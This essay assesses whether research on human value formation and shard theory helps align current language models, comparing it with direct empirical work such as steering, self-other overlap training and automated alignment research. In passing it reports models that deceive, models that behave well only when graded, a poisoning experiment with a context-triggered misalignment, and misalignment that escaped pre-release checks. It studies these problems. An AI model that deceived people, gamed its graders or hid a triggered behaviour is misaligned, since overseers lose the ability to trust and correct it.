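In 2022, a reader of Turner and Pope's case for studying people compared it to announcing that nuclear forces are an untapped source of energy. The reader said this is true, but the energy is untapped because nobody has found a good way to tap it. A defender replied that people have tried hard to harness nuclear energy, whereas alignment researchers have hardly tried to learn from how people form values. The reader wasn't persuaded, and answered that fusion research gets perhaps $500 million a year, nearly all of it for one approach. People back that approach, the reader said, because they know that fusion happens in nature, can trigger it under extreme conditions, and understand why the approach should work.

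Human kindness also happens in nature, but nobody can yet trigger it in a machine or explain in detail why a particular method should work. Another defender of the research argued that learning algorithms which generalise well are probably simple, so natural and artificial ones should resemble each other more than most alignment researchers assume. The defender expected AI systems' values to develop and interact in similar ways to human values, but not to be the same. That is a reason to think a method may exist, but the critic was asking what the method was.

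Byrnes has run into this difficulty himself. He spent much of 2024 working out how social instincts might function in the brain, which felt to him like "zipping down a street". In 2025 he tried to use the results to align AGI, which felt like wading through waist-deep mud. He explains that neuroscience questions come with a lot of experimental evidence, certainly have an answer, and are surrounded by things he already understands. None of this is true of aligning a machine that doesn't exist. His goal for 2026 was to produce pseudocode for reward functions and training environments and identify which parts people could test in advance, or else to prove that no solution exists. The plan he published in July, which he expects to fail, is still far from that goal.

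### What has crossed over so far?

Activation steering is the technique that most plausibly grew out of shard theory. Mini's team had made the maze network ignore the cheese by subtracting the activity that cheese normally causes. Turner and others then tried similar arithmetic on GPT-2, an early language model. They subtracted its internal activity on the word "Hate" from its activity on "Love" and added the result while the model was continuing other text, which made the continuations more affectionate. Steering is now a standard tool for studying and controlling language models.

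Shard theory gave Turner a reason to look for several goals inside one network, and he might not have studied mazes without it. But his technique, adding one pattern of activity to another, doesn't depend on the theory. It works just as well in a network without shards, and people working on image generators had already used the same kind of arithmetic to add smiles to pictures of faces. The evidence about humans contributed even less, since no part of the method is based on the brain.

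Pope's example was pre-training with human preferences, in which researchers mark text as good or bad while a model learns to predict it. Models trained this way produced offensive text much less often than models trained in the usual way. Pope welcomed the method because it seemed closer to how brains learn, but he was interpreting a result that already existed. An engineer could have thought of the method just by noticing that a model trained on offensive text will imitate it, and that preventing a habit may be easier than removing it. The comparison with the brain would deserve credit if it suggested a further change to pre-training that engineers had not thought of, and the change worked.

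Self-other overlap fine-tuning is a better example because its inventors did start from a finding about people. When you watch someone in pain, some of the same areas of your brain respond as when you are in pain yourself. Researchers at the company AE Studio wanted something similar in language models, so they trained models to have more similar internal activity for prompts about themselves and prompts about others. In results they presented in 2025, the trained models gave deceptive answers much less often in simple scenarios, such as one in which a burglar wants to know where to find something valuable.

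Here a finding about people suggested what to train for, and the training had the intended effect on the tests. It is unclear whether the finding was necessary, because ordinary training on honest answers might have worked as well. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of data and test the models on unfamiliar kinds of deception. The training may also have made the models worse at lying without making them care about anyone. To mislead a burglar, a model has to track the difference between its own information and the burglar's, and the training could blur the two. The method borrows a feature of empathy in adults but uses nothing about how people acquire it.

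The complaint that nobody has turned the human evidence into a method is slightly too broad, because researchers have turned some neuroscience into a method with promising early results. The complaint still holds for the research on value formation. It would no longer hold if developers predicted from children's development that changing when they gave rewards would make a model more honest, and it did.

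### Studying the people who grade

Findings about people can also apply to frontier models without any inference from brains to networks, because people already take part in training these models. In their paper on alignment as a human problem, Voudouris and colleagues begin by noting that we are handing increasingly important jobs to AI agents. Delegating a job to another person is fairly safe because social norms and institutions constrain what people do. These don't constrain an AI agent, which also works quickly, on a large scale, and in ways that are hard to follow. It may solve problems that most experts can't and then fail at something no expert would get wrong.

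Developers therefore depend on human judgements to shape and check these systems. But the systems produce more than people can review, and some of their output is too specialised for anyone to judge without help. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that the central challenge is to amplify human supervision so that it stays reliable, and they think the cognitive and social sciences have a major role in this.

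These mistakes can be ordinary. Psychologists have known for decades that an irrelevant number can skew people's estimates, an effect called anchoring. Suppose a rater who has just seen a reply with a score of 9 out of 10 tends to give the next reply a point more than it deserves. A reward model trained on these ratings doesn't receive the anchor as input, so it will associate the extra point with some feature of the second reply, and the language model will learn to produce more of that feature.

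Another proposal is to combine human reviewers with AI checkers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that human reviewers are fast becoming the least reliable part of the process as AI systems produce longer and more complex work. If a person misses 20% of harmful outputs and an AI checker misses 10%, only 2% will get past both, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But if the person misses everything the checker misses, 10% will get past both, the same as with the checker alone. Knowing which mistakes people make that machines don't is therefore immediately useful in practice.

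*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, is a good answer to anyone who thinks studying humans can't help with current models, but it gives little support to research on value formation. They list "the learning mechanisms that instill" human values among the fundamental open questions, but chose four others for the workshop: what AI should be aligned to, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how talking to AI changes our own values, and what human feedback measures. They also concede that cognitive science has so far had only a limited role in developing frontier AI, which they call a missed opportunity.

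Better supervision is limited because it gives a reward-seeking model no reason to behave well when nobody is grading it. But if models trained on corrected ratings also behaved better when they believed nobody was grading them, better supervision would be affecting their motives.

### If time is short

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how, after scepticism in 2025, many experts suddenly began predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent. In that scenario, AI systems would quickly build much better AI systems, and research that takes twenty years to produce results would come too late.

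A commenter called leogao drew this conclusion in February 2026, under *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*. leogao argued that if powerful AI arrives soon, the alignment of *current* models matters most directly, because they would begin improving AI. leogao was criticizing persona research and didn't mention shard theory or neuroscience, but the argument would apply to both with at least as much force, since persona researchers do study language models.

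Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a broader complaint in 2023, that too many alignment researchers were doing theory with little connection to real machine learning, such as MIRI's work on decision theory and Christiano's on mathematical arguments. He compared mechanistic interpretability to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing particle physics two hours before someone switches it on. He didn't discuss value formation. He was excited by work that used conceptual thinking to find a method that might still work on superhuman systems, then tested it on current ones. The grader-gap study fits this description well, but shard theory's early posts fit only the conceptual half.

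Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety after deciding there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He doesn't belong on this list, because he thinks current strategies will be enough and wasn't worried about running out of time.

Some researchers have changed direction for reasons much like Aschenbrenner's. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had largely given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now choose problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well, and measure their progress on test tasks. In its entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work on this full-time, several times as many as study brain-like AGI and human inductive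 biases combined.

Ngo objected in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. He had already argued that the uses of a real advance are hard to predict. He would like to see more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence.

This is a fair warning against judging all research by its plan for having an effect. But many people besides Newton had theories with no obvious use, and most of those theories stayed useless. Ngo's point gives us no way to tell whether shard theory will too. And if there really are only a few years left, the example of mechanics is not very reassuring, because it proved its worth over centuries.

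Direct work also has an impressive recent result. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described how Claude, working as an automated researcher, looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of language models. These included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's full report. Claude found fixes for all ten that improved the models' scores without making them less capable. The best fixes also helped on tests that Anthropic had held back, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

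For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. For example, if a model had started out honest 60% of the time, Claude's method would have raised that to 94%, while the human researchers' method would have raised it to 68%.

No research on value formation has helped anyone this much with a current model. The result also counts slightly against Byrnes's position, because a language model beat experienced people at a kind of AI research. But Claude could measure whether each attempt had worked, which someone trying to invent a new paradigm usually can't do.

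Much of alignment research has the same difficulty. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Whole fields of science have rejected good ideas or wasted years on bad ones, but they usually recovered because people kept testing and revising. An overly optimistic judgement that an AI is safe, however, could lead a company to release it before anyone finds the mistake. Automated researchers could produce such judgements without intending to deceive.

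There are already signs that good scores can be misleading. Qureshi reports that in one of Evans's experiments, researchers trained a model on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The model generally behaved normally, but became misaligned when the prompt resembled the context where it had learned the harmful recipes. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found in the cybersecurity incidents.

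A simple way to compare the two kinds of research is to measure the grader gap in Anthropic's models before and after Claude's fixes. If the gap shrank along with the deception, direct work would be changing motives without a theory of them, which would be a strong case for putting it first. If the models scored better on honesty but followed the grader as much as ever, the fixes would have left the main problem unsolved. Automation might even strengthen the case for theory. When a machine can easily improve any score it is given, people's time is better spent deciding what to score, and that requires some idea of what a good or bad motive looks like inside a model.

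### Can anyone test the theories?

In the same comment, leogao complains that persona research is unfalsifiable. Someone replied that thinking in terms of personas had probably helped guide Evans's experiments, but admitted that this might be wrong. The closest complaints about shard theory are Chan's, that he can't identify a shard, and Ngo's, that the theory isn't even a hypothesis. Both are sympathetic to theoretical work, so their complaints are harder to dismiss as impatience with theory.

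Ngo also offers a defence, arguing that alignment researchers should have treated their early concepts as "butterfly ideas", which rough handling would damage, instead of rushing to translate them for machine learning researchers. He grants that machine learning researchers are good at making others be precise. New ideas probably do need some protection, but shard theory is four years old, and an idea that nobody has made precise in that time may not be benefiting much from protection.

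Pope himself gives a reason to insist on tests. He told AXRP that deep learning, including learning in human brains, is "very, very difficult to reason about via analogy", and compared it to quantum mechanics. He was criticising people who theorise about AI without knowing the experimental results, but the warning applies equally to anyone who reasons from a child's motives to a network's, however much they know about both.

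A forecasting contest would be a reasonable test of whether shard theory can help developers. Researchers would write 20 pairs of training plans. The two plans in each pair would have the same tasks but different reward schedules. Shard theorists would predict which plan in each pair would produce the larger grader gap, and publish their predictions before anyone trained a model. The researchers would have to train several models on each plan, because random starting points can affect the result as much as the plan does.

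Someone who guessed would get about 10 right, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time. If the shard theorists did no better than guessing, the theory would be either wrong or too loose to apply. If they got 15, it would be worth asking ordinary machine learning researchers to predict the same 20 results. If those researchers also got 15, the theory would be testable and correct, but developers would learn nothing new from it.
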